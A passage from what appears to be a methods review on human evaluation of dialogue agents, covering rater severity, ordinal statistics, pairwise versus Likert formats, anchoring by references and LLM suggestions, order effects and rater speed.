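The tied conversations differ in quality. Liang and colleagues showed an expert 50 conversations that customers had given a 5, and the expert gave 27 of them a 4 or less. They also cite Amazon's own studies, in which users had a clear order of preference among conversations they had scored the same. The expert's lower scores don't prove the customers wrong, since a customer can enjoy a clumsy conversation and want another. But a researcher won't find those clumsy conversations by looking for low customer scores.

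Small differences in the customers' scores were also poor predictors of which conversation researchers would prefer. Two researchers compared about 400 pairs of these conversations and judged which one would leave a user more likely to come back. When the scores in a pair differed by one point, the researchers preferred the lower-scored conversation 45% of the time, which is close to chance. This fell to 38% for a gap of two points, 22% for three and 16% for four.

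These customers were unpaid and untrained, and each rated a conversation they had chosen to have. Paid raters with written guidelines may spread their scores more. Still, SOTOPIA had a similar problem: almost every conversation scored close to 0, the best possible mark, for obeying social rules. Current agents make fewer obvious mistakes than Gunrock did, so ceiling effects are probably a bigger problem now. A pilot study can reveal them before the main experiment. If a third of the pilot scores are at the top, the experimenter can redefine the highest option as something rarer or switch to pairwise comparison.

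### Strict raters and bad conversations

A conversation can get a low score because it was bad or because the rater was strict. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes using 200 written conversations in which one person recommends films to another. Prolific workers with native English proficiency read the conversations and rated 18 statements about qualities such as accuracy, satisfaction, rapport and humanness on a scale from 1 to 5. After removing 7 of the 124 workers for failed checks or implausible speed, the researchers had 1,053 sets of ratings, about five per conversation.

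In the first analysis, the single-rater intraclass correlation was 0.00 for 17 of the 18 qualities, which suggested that the ratings were unreliable. In a model that included each rater's severity, single-rater reliability ranged from 0.12 for humanness to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction. The reliability of the average of about five raters ranged from 0.41 to 0.69.

To see why severity matters, split each rating into parts:

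rating = overall average + dialogue + rater + residual

The dialogue part of a score is how much better or worse the conversation is than most. The rater part is how generous the rater is in general. The residual is everything else, including mood, misreading and personal taste. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the dialogue part. Suppose the dialogue, rater and residual variances are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so that one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.2. Averaging over five raters divides the rater and residual variances by five but doesn't change the dialogue variance, because all five read the same conversation. Reliability rises to about 0.56.

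| | One rater | Average of five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Severity counts as noise | 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7) = 0.20 | 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5/5 + 0.7/5) = 0.56 |
| Severity removed | 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7) = 0.30 | 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/5) = 0.68 |

The upper row applies if each conversation gets a different handful of raters and the experimenter takes plain averages, because some conversations will score lower just for having strict raters. The lower row applies if the same people rate everything, because their severity shifts all the scores equally and doesn't affect comparisons. A statistical model can also estimate severity and subtract it, but only if each rater scores several conversations and each conversation has several raters. Otherwise, the model can't separate severity from quality.

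The zeros in Müller and colleagues' first analysis look more like a failure to fit the model than a fact about the raters. They attribute the zeros to differences in severity, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. A model that ignores raters includes severity in the residual, which gives the upper row of the table, where the example has 0.20 rather than 0. Their second formula also keeps severity in the denominator, so the two analyses should have given nearly the same answer, as they did for one quality, transparency (0.22 in both). Krippendorff's alpha also counts severity as disagreement, as the example of Ana and Ben showed, and it came out between 0.14 and 0.28. A researcher who gets a reliability of exactly 0.00 should check the fit before throwing away the data.

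The corrected figures are still low. Müller and colleagues apply the customary standard, which counts anything under 0.50 as poor. With five raters, humanness, rapport and one other quality fall below that threshold. These qualities are close to the naturalness that raters are asked to judge in many agent experiments. The raters also failed to distinguish many of the 18 qualities. Their scores for satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system rose and fell together, as did their scores for accuracy, usefulness and ease of use. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every score. All the conversations were between people talking about films, so the exact figures may not hold for agents. Still, an experimenter who asks outside raters to score 18 qualities shouldn't expect each score to measure something different.

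### When an average of ratings is defensible

Ratings on a Likert-style scale are ordinal. A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may be smaller than the step from 4 to 5, for example because raters save the 5 for something exceptional. Averaging the ratings treats all the steps as equal.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, proved that averages can mislead even when the steps between ratings are equal, because of rounding. For example, a rater might privately judge quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and round up to the next whole number. If every reply from chatbot X is worth 3.0, X's average rating is 3. If half the replies from chatbot Y are worth 2.1 and half are worth 3.1, they get 3s and 4s, and Y's average rating is 3.5. Y's true average is 0.4 points lower than X's, but its average rating is 0.5 points higher. This reversal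 can happen only when the true averages are within a point of each other, but most published comparisons are that close. In the Werewolf study, the biggest gap was 0.7 on a 7-point scale.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, which make the rounding negligible. Ji and colleagues used one such scale, a slider. Standardising each rater's scores doesn't help if the scale's steps are unequal.

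The alternative is to keep the scale and change the analysis. An ordinal model assumes that each rater has a continuous impression of quality, which cutpoints divide into the available options. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) explain how to find the cutpoints from the scores. If impressions follow a standard normal curve and 10% of the scores are 1, the first cutpoint is at −1.28, because 10% of the curve lies below that value. If another 15% are 2, the second cutpoint is at −0.67, which has 25% of the curve below it. The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced. A better chatbot shifts the whole curve to the right while the cutpoints stay the same. With a shift of 0.5, the share of 1s falls from 10% to about 4%, and the share of 2s from 15% to about 8%. In practice, software estimates the cutpoints and the shift together from all the scores, and the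 shift measures how much better one system is.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, measured how much better ordinal models detect differences between systems than equivalent models that treat scores as ordinary numbers. They estimated variation from real ratings of generated text, simulated thousands of ratings of two systems with a known difference, and counted how often each model detected it. The ordinal model always did better, and with 50 items it was about as powerful as the other model with 100. Its advantage was greatest when ratings were noisy, differences small and samples modest, as is typical in dialogue experiments. However, the simulation favours the ordinal model because the researchers also used an ordinal model to generate the scores, and real ratings may not fit one as well.

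Ratings from the same person are also not independent. Suppose ten raters each score 20 conversations from one chatbot, and ten other people do the same for another chatbot. With the variances used above, the standard error of each chatbot's average is √(0.5/10 + 1.0/200), or 0.23. A t-test that treats the 200 scores as independent gives √(1.5/200), or 0.09, so it would find many differences that come only from which people rated which chatbot. A mixed model avoids this by estimating a separate effect for each rater and each conversation. Howcroft and Rieser's version also allows for raters who personally prefer one of the systems. An ordinal mixed model handles both the uneven steps and the repeated ratings from the same person.

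Researchers haven't settled how much of this is necessary. According to Syiem and Velloso, they largely agree that the answers to a single Likert-style question shouldn't go into an analysis that assumes equal steps, but they still disagree about totals or averages over several related questions. Researchers often don't follow even the rule they agree on. Syiem and Velloso sampled 94 papers from the 2024 meeting of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and found that 319 of 527 statistical tests on ordinal data assumed equal steps. These included the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which the Werewolf study used. Researchers often regard it as suitable for ordinal data, but it assumes equal steps because it starts by subtracting one score from another.

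Dialogue experiments can use an average to describe scores if the paper also shows how many conversations got each score. The average can also reasonably support a conclusion when the gap between systems is large compared with its uncertainty, the scores don't cluster at one end of the scale, and the same raters scored every system. If any rater or conversation contributes more than one score, the significance test has to account for it, usually with a mixed model. An ordinal mixed model is worth the extra effort for a single question with few options, especially if the gap is small or nearly half the answers are 5.

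### One set of conversations, four groups of raters

People might use the same scale differently because of their background or their part in the conversation. In the experiment by Finch and colleagues, the 46 students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, 100 for each. They rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on eight qualities and, after every second conversation, chose the better of the last two on each quality. The outside students, crowdworkers and chatbot developers then read conversations and did the same tasks, with the same instructions and time limits. The crowdworkers rated all 400 conversations, but the 8 outside students rated only 228 and the 3 developers 177.

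The groups seldom agreed about individual conversations. Finch and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha for every pair of groups and every quality, in both formats. Only 6 of the 96 values were above 0.5, and all 6 involved the developers. For overall quality on the 1–5 scale, the values ranged from 0.23 to 0.51. Much of this disagreement is between individuals, whatever group they belong to. Across the eight qualities, alpha averaged 0.28 between two crowdworkers who rated the same conversation, and 0.20 between a crowdworker and the student who had taken part in it.

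The groups' comparisons of the chatbots were more alike. For each pair of chatbots, Finch and colleagues computed an effect size, which for ratings is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. They then measured how much the effect size changed between groups of raters. When developers were excluded, the average change was rarely above 0.2 for the 1–5 ratings, but it was larger for the pairwise choices.

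Raters can disagree about individual conversations and still produce similar comparisons of chatbots, because a chatbot's score averages over many conversations. With the variances from the previous example, one rating has a reliability of only 0.20. But if 100 different people each rate one conversation with a chatbot, the standard error of the average is √(1.5/100), or 0.12. Two chatbots that differ by half a point will usually come out in the right order, even though any single rating is mostly noise. Differences in strictness between groups don't affect this comparison either, as the earlier example of groups A and B showed.

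With 100 conversations per chatbot, the effect sizes from two groups with identical opinions would still differ by chance, by about 0.15 on average. A change of 0.2 is therefore little evidence that students and crowdworkers want different things. But it is about half the effect size for overall quality in these groups, which was only 0.36 to 0.39, so an experimenter comparing two similar chatbots could easily get a clear difference from one group and almost none from another.

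The pairwise choices probably varied more because they contain less information. The 400 conversations produced 400 ratings for each quality but only 200 choices, and a choice doesn't show how much better the winner was. The comparison between formats isn't perfectly fair because Finch and colleagues had to use a different effect size for choices, based on how often each chatbot won.

The developers were the exception in both formats. They agreed with the other groups about individual conversations at least as well as anyone did, but they saw the largest differences between chatbots in 15 of 16 cases. For grammar, their average effect size on the 1–5 scale was 1.10, against 0.58 or less in the other groups. Finch and colleagues suggest that developers gave more extreme scores when they disagreed with other people. They sensibly advise against using developers to predict what ordinary users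 will think, though this advice is based on only three developers.

Taking part in the conversation affected how raters scored some qualities. Students and crowdworkers who only read the conversations gave more similar scores than any other two groups on whether a chatbot contradicted itself and how informative it was. Finch and colleagues think readers judge these qualities more objectively because they have no feelings about the conversation.

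All raters in the four groups were native English speakers, so the similarity between students and crowdworkers may not hold for raters who learned English later in life. The same limitation applies to the results of Müller and colleagues.

### Pairwise comparison or Likert ratings?

The usual argument for pairwise comparison is that people are better at comparing two things than at keeping a steady standard for one. It also avoids the limit of a top score, and a rater's severity doesn't matter because even a strict rater has to pick a winner. The two researchers who compared pairs for Liang and colleagues agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83, but both had experience with conversational systems and one had spent over a year studying these ratings. Among Finch and colleagues' crowdworkers, comparison improved agreement on overall quality, with an alpha of 0.47 when two workers judged the same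 pair and 0.29 on the 1–5 scale. On emotional understanding and engagement, however, pairwise agreement was lower than agreement on the scale.

The 400 conversations came from an earlier project by the same team. For *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) had crowdworkers evaluate them in four ways and counted how often each method found a significant difference between two chatbots. Four distinct chatbots made six pairs, so across eight qualities there were 48 possible differences. Pairwise comparison found 6 differences at p < 0.05, using samples of 32 comparisons per pair. With samples of 32 conversations per chatbot, one rating per conversation found 18 and a rating for every turn found 26. For overall quality alone, pairwise comparison and whole-conversation ratings found one difference each. Nobody knows which differences were real, so a higher count doesn't prove that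 a method is better.

Pairwise comparison was also slower, with a median of 4.4 minutes per dialogue against 2.8 for a whole-conversation rating. Rating every turn took 19.9 minutes. Whether pairwise comparison is slower depends on the material. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), an experiment on computer-generated gestures, raters finished each page about six seconds faster with pairwise choices than with ratings. Reading a second 30-turn conversation takes far longer than watching a second gesture clip.

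The fourth method in *Don't Forget Your ABC's* may be the best option for measuring specific faults. Crowdworkers went through a conversation turn by turn and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the chatbot had just contradicted itself. Answers to this question alone distinguished five of the six pairs of chatbots, while 1–5 ratings of consistency distinguished two. Raters also agreed more on most of the yes-or-no labels than on the ratings and comparisons. The full set of labels took a median of 15.2 minutes per dialogue, but an experimenter interested in a single fault needs only the label for that fault.

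Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, found that the best format depends on how the chatbots differ. They compared BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook, with three versions they expected to be worse. One gave shorter replies, one was a much smaller model and one was not trained on conversation datasets. The table shows how often the standard version won when raters said which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation. For the ratings, they drew a score at random for each of the two versions and counted how often the standard version's was higher.

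| What differed | Pairwise, whole conversations | Pairwise, turn by turn | 1–5 rating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of replies | 77% | 74% | 58% |
| Size of the model | 56% | 49% | 60% |
| Training on conversations | 70% | 93% | 71% |

Pairwise comparison was much better at detecting longer replies, probably because the difference is obvious when two conversations are shown side by side. However, a user talks to one agent at a time and may never notice the length, so pairwise comparison can exaggerate a difference that matters little in use. Turn-by-turn choices were best at detecting the version without conversation training, whose replies often made no sense in context. For the small model, where the difference was subtle, the plain rating did slightly better than either kind of comparison.

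Smith and colleagues found that ratings depended heavily on the day they collected them, perhaps because different workers were online, so they had to test all the chatbots at the same time to get a fair comparison. The other experiments couldn't reveal this problem. It makes an average of 4.2 from last year's paper a poor baseline for a new system, even with an identical questionnaire. Pairwise comparison also requires testing the old system again, and ten systems make 45 possible pairs.

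For most experiments with several agents, the evidence favours Likert-style ratings, as long as the same raters score every agent in the same period and the scores don't cluster at the top of the scale. Pairwise comparison makes more sense for two versions of one agent that both do well, because raters using a 5-point scale would give nearly everything a 5. It should not be the only measure when failures are serious. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that people may prefer one system's output more than half the time and still not want that system, because it occasionally fails catastrophically. For example, an agent could win 60% of its comparisons through warmer small talk while booking the wrong room in one conversation out of ten.

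## Experiments on anchoring by reference scores and machine suggestions

Santhanam and Shaikh got their most consistent ratings when they showed raters a reference reply with a fixed score of 100, and they suspected that anchoring bias was part of the reason. Suppose three raters think a reply is worth 40, 60 and 80, and each moves halfway towards 100. Their scores become 70, 80 and 90. The gap between the highest and lowest scores has halved, though no rater has read the reply more carefully. If the reply was really worth 60, the average is now 20 points too high.

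A simple model describes the pull:

rating = (1 − w) × own judgement + w × anchor

The weight w is 0 for a rater who ignores the anchor and 1 for a rater who copies it. An anchor that is the same for every conversation shrinks the differences between raters and the differences between conversations equally, so the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares the two, hardly changes. The ICC can still rise if the reference gives raters a common unit, for example when some would otherwise score out of 10 and others out of 100.

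An anchor that changes from one conversation to the next, such as a score suggested by a machine, can do more damage because it moves all the raters in the same direction on each conversation. In the earlier example, the variances were 0.3 for dialogues, 0.5 for raters and 0.7 for the residual, so a single rater had a reliability of 0.20. If the raters see suggestions from a machine that scores at random, with the same spread as one rater's scores, and they all move halfway towards each suggestion, reliability rises to 0.60, but the correlation between a rating and the conversation's true quality falls from 0.45 to 0.32.

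### A reply worth 100

Santhanam and colleagues tested how a reference reply and its score affected ratings by 77 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker saw 50 sets, each with a Reddit conversation and three models' replies to it, and gave every reply one number for readability and one for coherence. Workers in the reference groups also saw a standard reply from the original conversation, with a value of 100 for both qualities. The other workers saw neither. The researchers also varied whether the two questions appeared on one screen or on separate screens, and randomly assigned 18 to 22 workers to each group in this 2×2 design.

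| Questions | Reference | Workers | Average rating | ICC, readability | ICC, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On one screen | None | 18 | 58.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| On one screen | 100 | 22 | 72.94 | 0.921 | 0.855 |
| On separate screens | None | 18 | 61.25 | 0.874 | 0.151 |
| On separate screens | 100 | 19 | 69.02 | 0.835 | 0.727 |

With both questions on one screen, the reference group's average rating was 14 points above the other group's 58.92, about a third of the way to 100. The difference was larger for readability (83.13 against 64.97) than for coherence (62.74 against 52.89). With separate screens, the overall difference was 8 points, and Santhanam and colleagues suggest that separating the questions may reduce anchoring.

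The results for agreement are more mixed. On separate screens, the reference raised the average readability rating but slightly lowered the ICC. Agreement on coherence fell to 0.151 without a reference, but a few workers may have caused this. Agreement was 0.46 among the 11 workers in that group who had never rated conversations before, and −0.88, far outside the usual range, among the 7 who had.

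All four averages are below 100, so a higher average is also closer to 100. Workers may have moved their ratings towards that number, or they may have found the Reddit reply unimpressive and thought better of the models' replies by comparison. Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the text, because the two always appeared together. They describe the study as exploratory and did not register their predictions in advance.

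The replies came from recurrent neural networks, an older kind of model that often produced dull or repetitive text. The definition of readability even required that a reply not repeat a word several times in a row. A current LLM may well write a better reply than the Reddit user did, and a reference value of 100 could then lower its scores instead of raising them.

### Fast and slow raters

Workers took 57 minutes on average to give 300 scores, or about 11 seconds per score. Santhanam and colleagues split each group into workers who were faster than average and workers who were slower. To their surprise, the faster workers generally agreed with each other more than the slower ones did.

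| Questions | Reference | Faster workers: ICC, readability / coherence | Slower workers: ICC, readability / coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one screen | None | 0.75 / 0.63 (11 workers) | 0.23 / 0.59 (7) |
| On one screen | 100 | 0.86 / 0.785 (11) | 0.83 / 0.68 (11) |
| On separate screens | None | 0.85 / −0.03 (14) | 0 / 0 (4) |
| On separate screens | 100 | 0.726 / 0.76 (14) | 0.556 / −0.20 (5) |

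The paper gives conflicting sizes for three of these groups. For example, for separate screens without a reference, the table of ICCs lists 14 faster and 4 slower workers, while the table of average ratings lists 4 faster and 14 slower. The published overall average of 61.25 matches the table of ICCs, since 14 faster workers averaging 61.96 and 4 slower ones averaging 58.75 give exactly that figure, while swapping the group sizes gives 59.46. The same check supports the table of ICCs for the other two groups. So the slower groups were the tiny ones, although the paper's text warns about the size of the faster ones.

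Group size probably explains part of the difference in consistency. Santhanam and colleagues don't state which form of ICC they used, but if the figures describe group averages, larger groups have an advantage. By the Spearman-Brown formula, five workers as consistent as the 14 faster ones in the bottom row would reach about 0.49 for readability, while the five slower workers reached 0.556. In the only comparison between groups of equal size, the faster workers were ahead by 0.03 for readability and about 0.1 for coherence. In the 2019 experiment, slower workers were more consistent in this same format.

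The average ratings by speed raise a bigger problem for the main result. With both questions on one screen, faster workers averaged 73.53 with the reference and 71.19 without it, a difference of about 2 points. Slower workers averaged 72.35 with it and 39.65 without it. Nearly all of the 14-point effect therefore depends on seven slow workers who gave low ratings when they had no reference. They may have rated carefully and thought the replies were poor, or they may have assumed the scale stopped at 50, since the screen didn't show what score a good reply should get.

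With separate screens, the reference again made a difference of only 2 points among faster workers. The difference among slower workers was 24 points, but this time it came from five people who gave unusually high scores with the reference. Perhaps slower workers studied the reference more closely and so gave scores closer to it, but with groups this small, one or two people could produce either pattern.

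The workers also chose their own pace, so the comparison can't show that hurrying makes raters more consistent. The recorded time covers the whole task and may include breaks, because workers had up to four hours. Santhanam and colleagues propose recording the time for each question and imposing a strict deadline on some raters.

### Is a shared reference a form of training?

Defenders of the reference can reply that raters need one. A magnitude estimate has no unit until someone defines it, and a reply marked 100 gives raters a standard, as a graded sample essay does for new examiners. Similar practices draw no objections. The SpokenUS evaluators heard practice clips of high and low quality, and the SOTOPIA instructions included good and bad examples. Endpoint labels also set a standard, though perhaps a different one for people who read them in a second language. On this view, raters agree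 more because the reference has trained them successfully.

*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) introduced the method that Santhanam and colleagues later tested, and its results give this reply some support. Crowdworkers rated sentences that three systems had generated from structured data. When workers judged each quality in a separate task, the ICC for naturalness was 0.12 on a 6-point scale, 0.27 when they rated one sentence at a time against a reference with a fixed value, and 0.42 when they rated all three systems' sentences together against the reference. So part of the improvement came from seeing the competing sentences side by side. The last format was also the only one to separate all three systems on overall quality, which a uniform pull towards one number would not explain.

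Moving the reference value would help distinguish training from bias. Suppose one group of raters sees a reference reply valued at 100, and another group sees the same reply valued at 200. Raters who use the reference value as a unit will give a reply half as good as the reference 50 in the first group and 100 in the second. If raters are only pulled towards the value, their scores will be higher in the second group but less than double. For example, if they would have given the reply 50 without a reference, and w is 0.3, their scores are 65 and 95. Dividing each score by the reference value gives 0.5 in both groups for the trained raters, but 0.65 and 0.475 for the anchored ones.

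A second test would keep the reference score at 100 but replace the reference with a weaker reply. Raters who compare each reply with the reference should then give higher scores, while raters who look only at the reference score should not change theirs.

Santhanam and Shaikh came close to running the first test when they used a formula to set the reference value for each conversation. They don't report how the ratings changed with this value, but ratings of readability and coherence were almost as strongly correlated as when the value was fixed at 100 (0.77 versus 0.79). The fixed value therefore can't be the main reason raters didn't clearly distinguish the two qualities.

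Neither test shows whether the ratings became more accurate, because measuring accuracy requires an outside criterion. Researchers in machine translation have come closest to providing one. They often ask raters to compare a machine's translation with a human one, so that the raters don't need to know the original language.

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, had 20 native English speakers rate the same 100 machine translations from Chinese on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters were split into four groups of five, and each group had a different professional translation as its reference. The groups' average scores were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74. One machine translation with the phrase "beyond the control of you" averaged 3.4 in the group whose reference used "beyond your control", and between 2.0 and 2.8 in the groups whose references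 expressed the idea differently. Pairs of raters also agreed slightly more when they shared a reference (kappa 0.197) than when they did not (0.163). Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases raters.

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) disputed this in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*. They found errors in the confidence intervals for kappa, and the corrected intervals overlap. They also pointed out that individual raters with the same reference differed by up to 0.97 points, more than the 0.76 points between the highest and lowest group averages. This second argument is weaker, because averages of five people should vary much less than individuals do. Given how much raters within each group differed, chance alone would usually spread the four averages over only about 0.3 points. Unless the groups differed from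 the start, the references probably shifted the scores.

Ma and colleagues then compared ratings made against ordinary references with an outside criterion. Professional translators corrected each machine translation after reading the original, without seeing any reference. A corrected version should differ from the machine's only where the machine was wrong, so it gives no advantage to translations that resemble someone else's wording. Crowdworkers rated every translation once against an ordinary reference and once against its corrected version, with at least 15 ratings per translation each time. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for Chinese to English and 0.854 for English to Spanish. Only two translations were clear outliers. The reference for one contained a mistake, and for the other, the reference and the machine had both translated an ambiguous phrase correctly but with different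 meanings.

Both teams may be right about part of the problem. Ma and colleagues standardised their scores and looked at correlations, so they would not have noticed if a reference made all raters stricter. Such a shift does little harm when every system is scored with the same references, but it affects a claim that a system's replies average 4 out of 5.

A reference reply in a dialogue is riskier than a reference translation. Two correct translations of a sentence must mean roughly the same thing, but two good replies may have nothing in common, as in the earlier example of accepting or declining a film invitation. Researchers could use planted errors as the outside criterion in a dialogue experiment, inserting contradictions into half the conversations and comparing how well raters with and without a reference notice them. If the reference trains raters well, those who see it should find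 more contradictions without raising more false alarms.

### Suggestions from a language model

Raters use one reference for many judgements, but an LLM can suggest an answer for every item. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how far people follow such suggestions, in a preregistered experiment with 410 Prolific workers and more than 7,000 annotations. The workers read excerpts from recorded community discussions and marked which themes each contained, a task that is subjective in a similar way to scoring quality. The main dataset had 200 excerpts about health and vaccination in New York, with 20 possible labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism".

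One group of workers labelled the excerpts without help. A second saw a list of "Suggested tags" from GPT-4 below each excerpt, and a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. A fourth saw the suggested labels already highlighted in the interface. Five workers labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. The researchers repeated the second condition twice, once with suggestions from Llama 3.1 and once with suggestions from GPT-4 on discussions from Boston.

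Among workers who saw no suggestions, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested were chosen by a majority. Among workers who saw the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%. The share that all five workers chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest for the highlighted labels. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how helpful they found them.

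The suggestions didn't save time. Workers without suggestions spent 54 seconds on each excerpt, while those with GPT-4's suggestions spent between 66 and 79 seconds, which included answering an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better on the questions that checked basic understanding.

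The suggestions also made a rare motive in the discussions look like one of the more common ones. Without help, workers found only 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data. With GPT-4's list, they found 19.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels as the correct answers for testing the models. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The same GPT-4 labels averaged 0.47 when judged against workers who had no help and 0.79 when judged against workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. For one label, on trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

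This is circular validation, because the model helps write the answers that researchers use to grade it. A change in the reference labels can affect scores even in less extreme cases. In *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026), one annotator's unchanged output scored 91.62 against one set of labels and 86.67 against another. In a dialogue experiment, circularity can arise when raters see an LLM judge's score and only have to confirm or correct it. People checked the LLM's findings in a similar way in *Inter-Agent Influence*, so their 76% raw agreement may be higher than independent readers would have reached.

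Some of the rise in F1 could be a real improvement in the labels. Someone choosing from 20 labels will overlook a few, and a suggestion can remind them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual study that labelled attributes of speakers, found that human annotators doing routine work usually chose correct labels but often missed about half of those that applied. The LLM found some of the missing labels. These figures come from a subset chosen because of disagreements, so they probably exaggerate how much people miss in ordinary work.

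Schroeder and colleagues had no outside criterion for telling whether suggestions served as reminders or unduly influenced workers. Scoring GPT-4 against workers who had seen only Llama's suggestions would be a useful check. Real reminders should improve GPT-4's score there too, but mistakes that the two models share would also improve it. Planting deliberately wrong suggestions would be a more direct test, because workers who use suggestions only as reminders should reject them.

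In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports, a task with known answers. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct any errors they spotted. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. A similar problem could arise if raters have to write an explanation only when they disagree with an LLM judge, because agreeing is then less work.

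The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* made their own decisions before seeing the model's. Dialogue raters can do the same, and researchers should use these first scores to test the judge. If raters later revise a score because the judge's output drew their attention to something they had missed, the revised score may describe the conversation better, but it is no longer independent evidence about the judge.

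### The previous item as an anchor

Even without a reference score or a machine suggestion, a rater has the previous conversation in mind. A poor conversation could make the next one look better by contrast, or it could lead the rater to score the next one lower. The best experiments on rating order use items much shorter than a dialogue, so the size of these effects may differ for dialogues.

In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) analysed ratings of machine translations on a 100-point slider. They predicted each score from the same worker's previous score and the translation's average score across workers. If order had no effect, the previous score would not improve the prediction. Each extra point on the previous score raised the next score by 0.03 points for reliable workers and by 0.19 points for workers who had failed the quality checks. The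 0.03 figure may be too low, because all the workers on a batch saw its translations in the same order, so the average score already included any order effect they shared.

The shared order also meant that hiring more workers didn't solve the problem. Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one when each had a single rating, and still 0.12 higher when the researchers averaged 15 ratings. In two yes-or-no tasks, workers were instead less likely to repeat the answer they had just given.

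An item's position in the session also affects its score. In an experiment in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers rated five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Scores for the different items were close together at the start of the session and further apart at the end. The worst items got lower scores when they came late, and the best item got a somewhat higher one. Workers may have avoided extreme scores until they knew what the other items were like.

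Ratings can also change over a session for other reasons. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that people were 4.5 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet in a batch offensive than the first. The researchers suspect fatigue or boredom, but their data can't establish the cause.

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order. Order effects then differ from worker to worker and tend to average out. In a comparison of two systems, randomising also prevents one system's conversations from always following the other's failures.

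The results also suggest that practice helps. Among reliable workers, the influence of the previous score fell by about two thirds between the first and last third of a 100-item batch. Dialogue raters seldom get that much practice. The Werewolf raters watched six games each, and the SpokenUS evaluators scored fewer than 50 conversations. A few practice conversations, including a very good one and a very bad one, would at least show raters the range of quality before their scores count.

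## Evidence on rater speed and time limits

A rater may finish a conversation quickly because they read fast, skip most of it, or have a time limit. When raters choose their own pace, as Santhanam and colleagues' workers did, the faster ones may agree more with each other simply because they are better at the task. Experimenters can test the effect of hurrying by setting a maximum time and varying it at random. They can also set a minimum time, which prevents early submission but doesn't ensure that raters read the conversation.

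### How long reading takes

A rater reading 240 words a minute needs 6 minutes and 15 seconds to read a 1,500-word dialogue. Eight scores at ten seconds each bring the total to about seven and a half minutes. Comparing two such dialogues takes twelve and a half minutes of reading. Reading speeds vary, so these estimates are rough, but they help identify implausible times. A rater who submits scores for one dialogue after two minutes would have had to read 750 words a minute, even with no time spent scoring.

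One rater in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) may not have read the stories in full. Seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories on six qualities. The stories were about 500 words long, so a pair takes a little over four minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The median time across all comparisons was 5.2 minutes, which is plausible. But the fastest rater's median was 108 seconds, and reading both stories in that time would require at least 550 words a minute, even if scoring took no time.

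The researchers kept this person's ratings. The rater was an English major and professional reader who had worked at a steady pace, and removing the ratings changed the models' overall win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 points. Removing some of the slower raters changed them by up to 4.1 points.

The removal test is weaker than it looks because, when seven people judge the same pairs, dropping one changes the average by only a seventh of the difference between that person and the other six. If the other six prefer one model's stories 60% of the time, a rater who chooses at random changes the result by only 1.4 percentage points. Comparing raters' choices pair by pair would be a better check, because a rater choosing at random would agree with each of the others only about half the time.

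### When raters choose their own pace

*The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments* (Qarout, Checco and Demartini, 2016) compared the judgments of 120 workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower with those of trained assessors. Each worker judged whether 30 documents were relevant to a topic. Every worker who finished in under 500 seconds, or about 17 seconds per document, had an accuracy below 0.8. Most who took 500 to 1,800 seconds scored between 0.6 and 1.

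Qarout and colleagues concluded that a minimum time can filter out people who answer at random, but that completion time is otherwise a poor guide to quality. They used a single topic and no quality checks, so their workers may have included more careless people than a typical experiment would.

Accuracy can also be misleading here. In half of the batches, 27 of the 30 documents were irrelevant, so a worker could have scored 0.9 on those batches by marking every document irrelevant without opening any.

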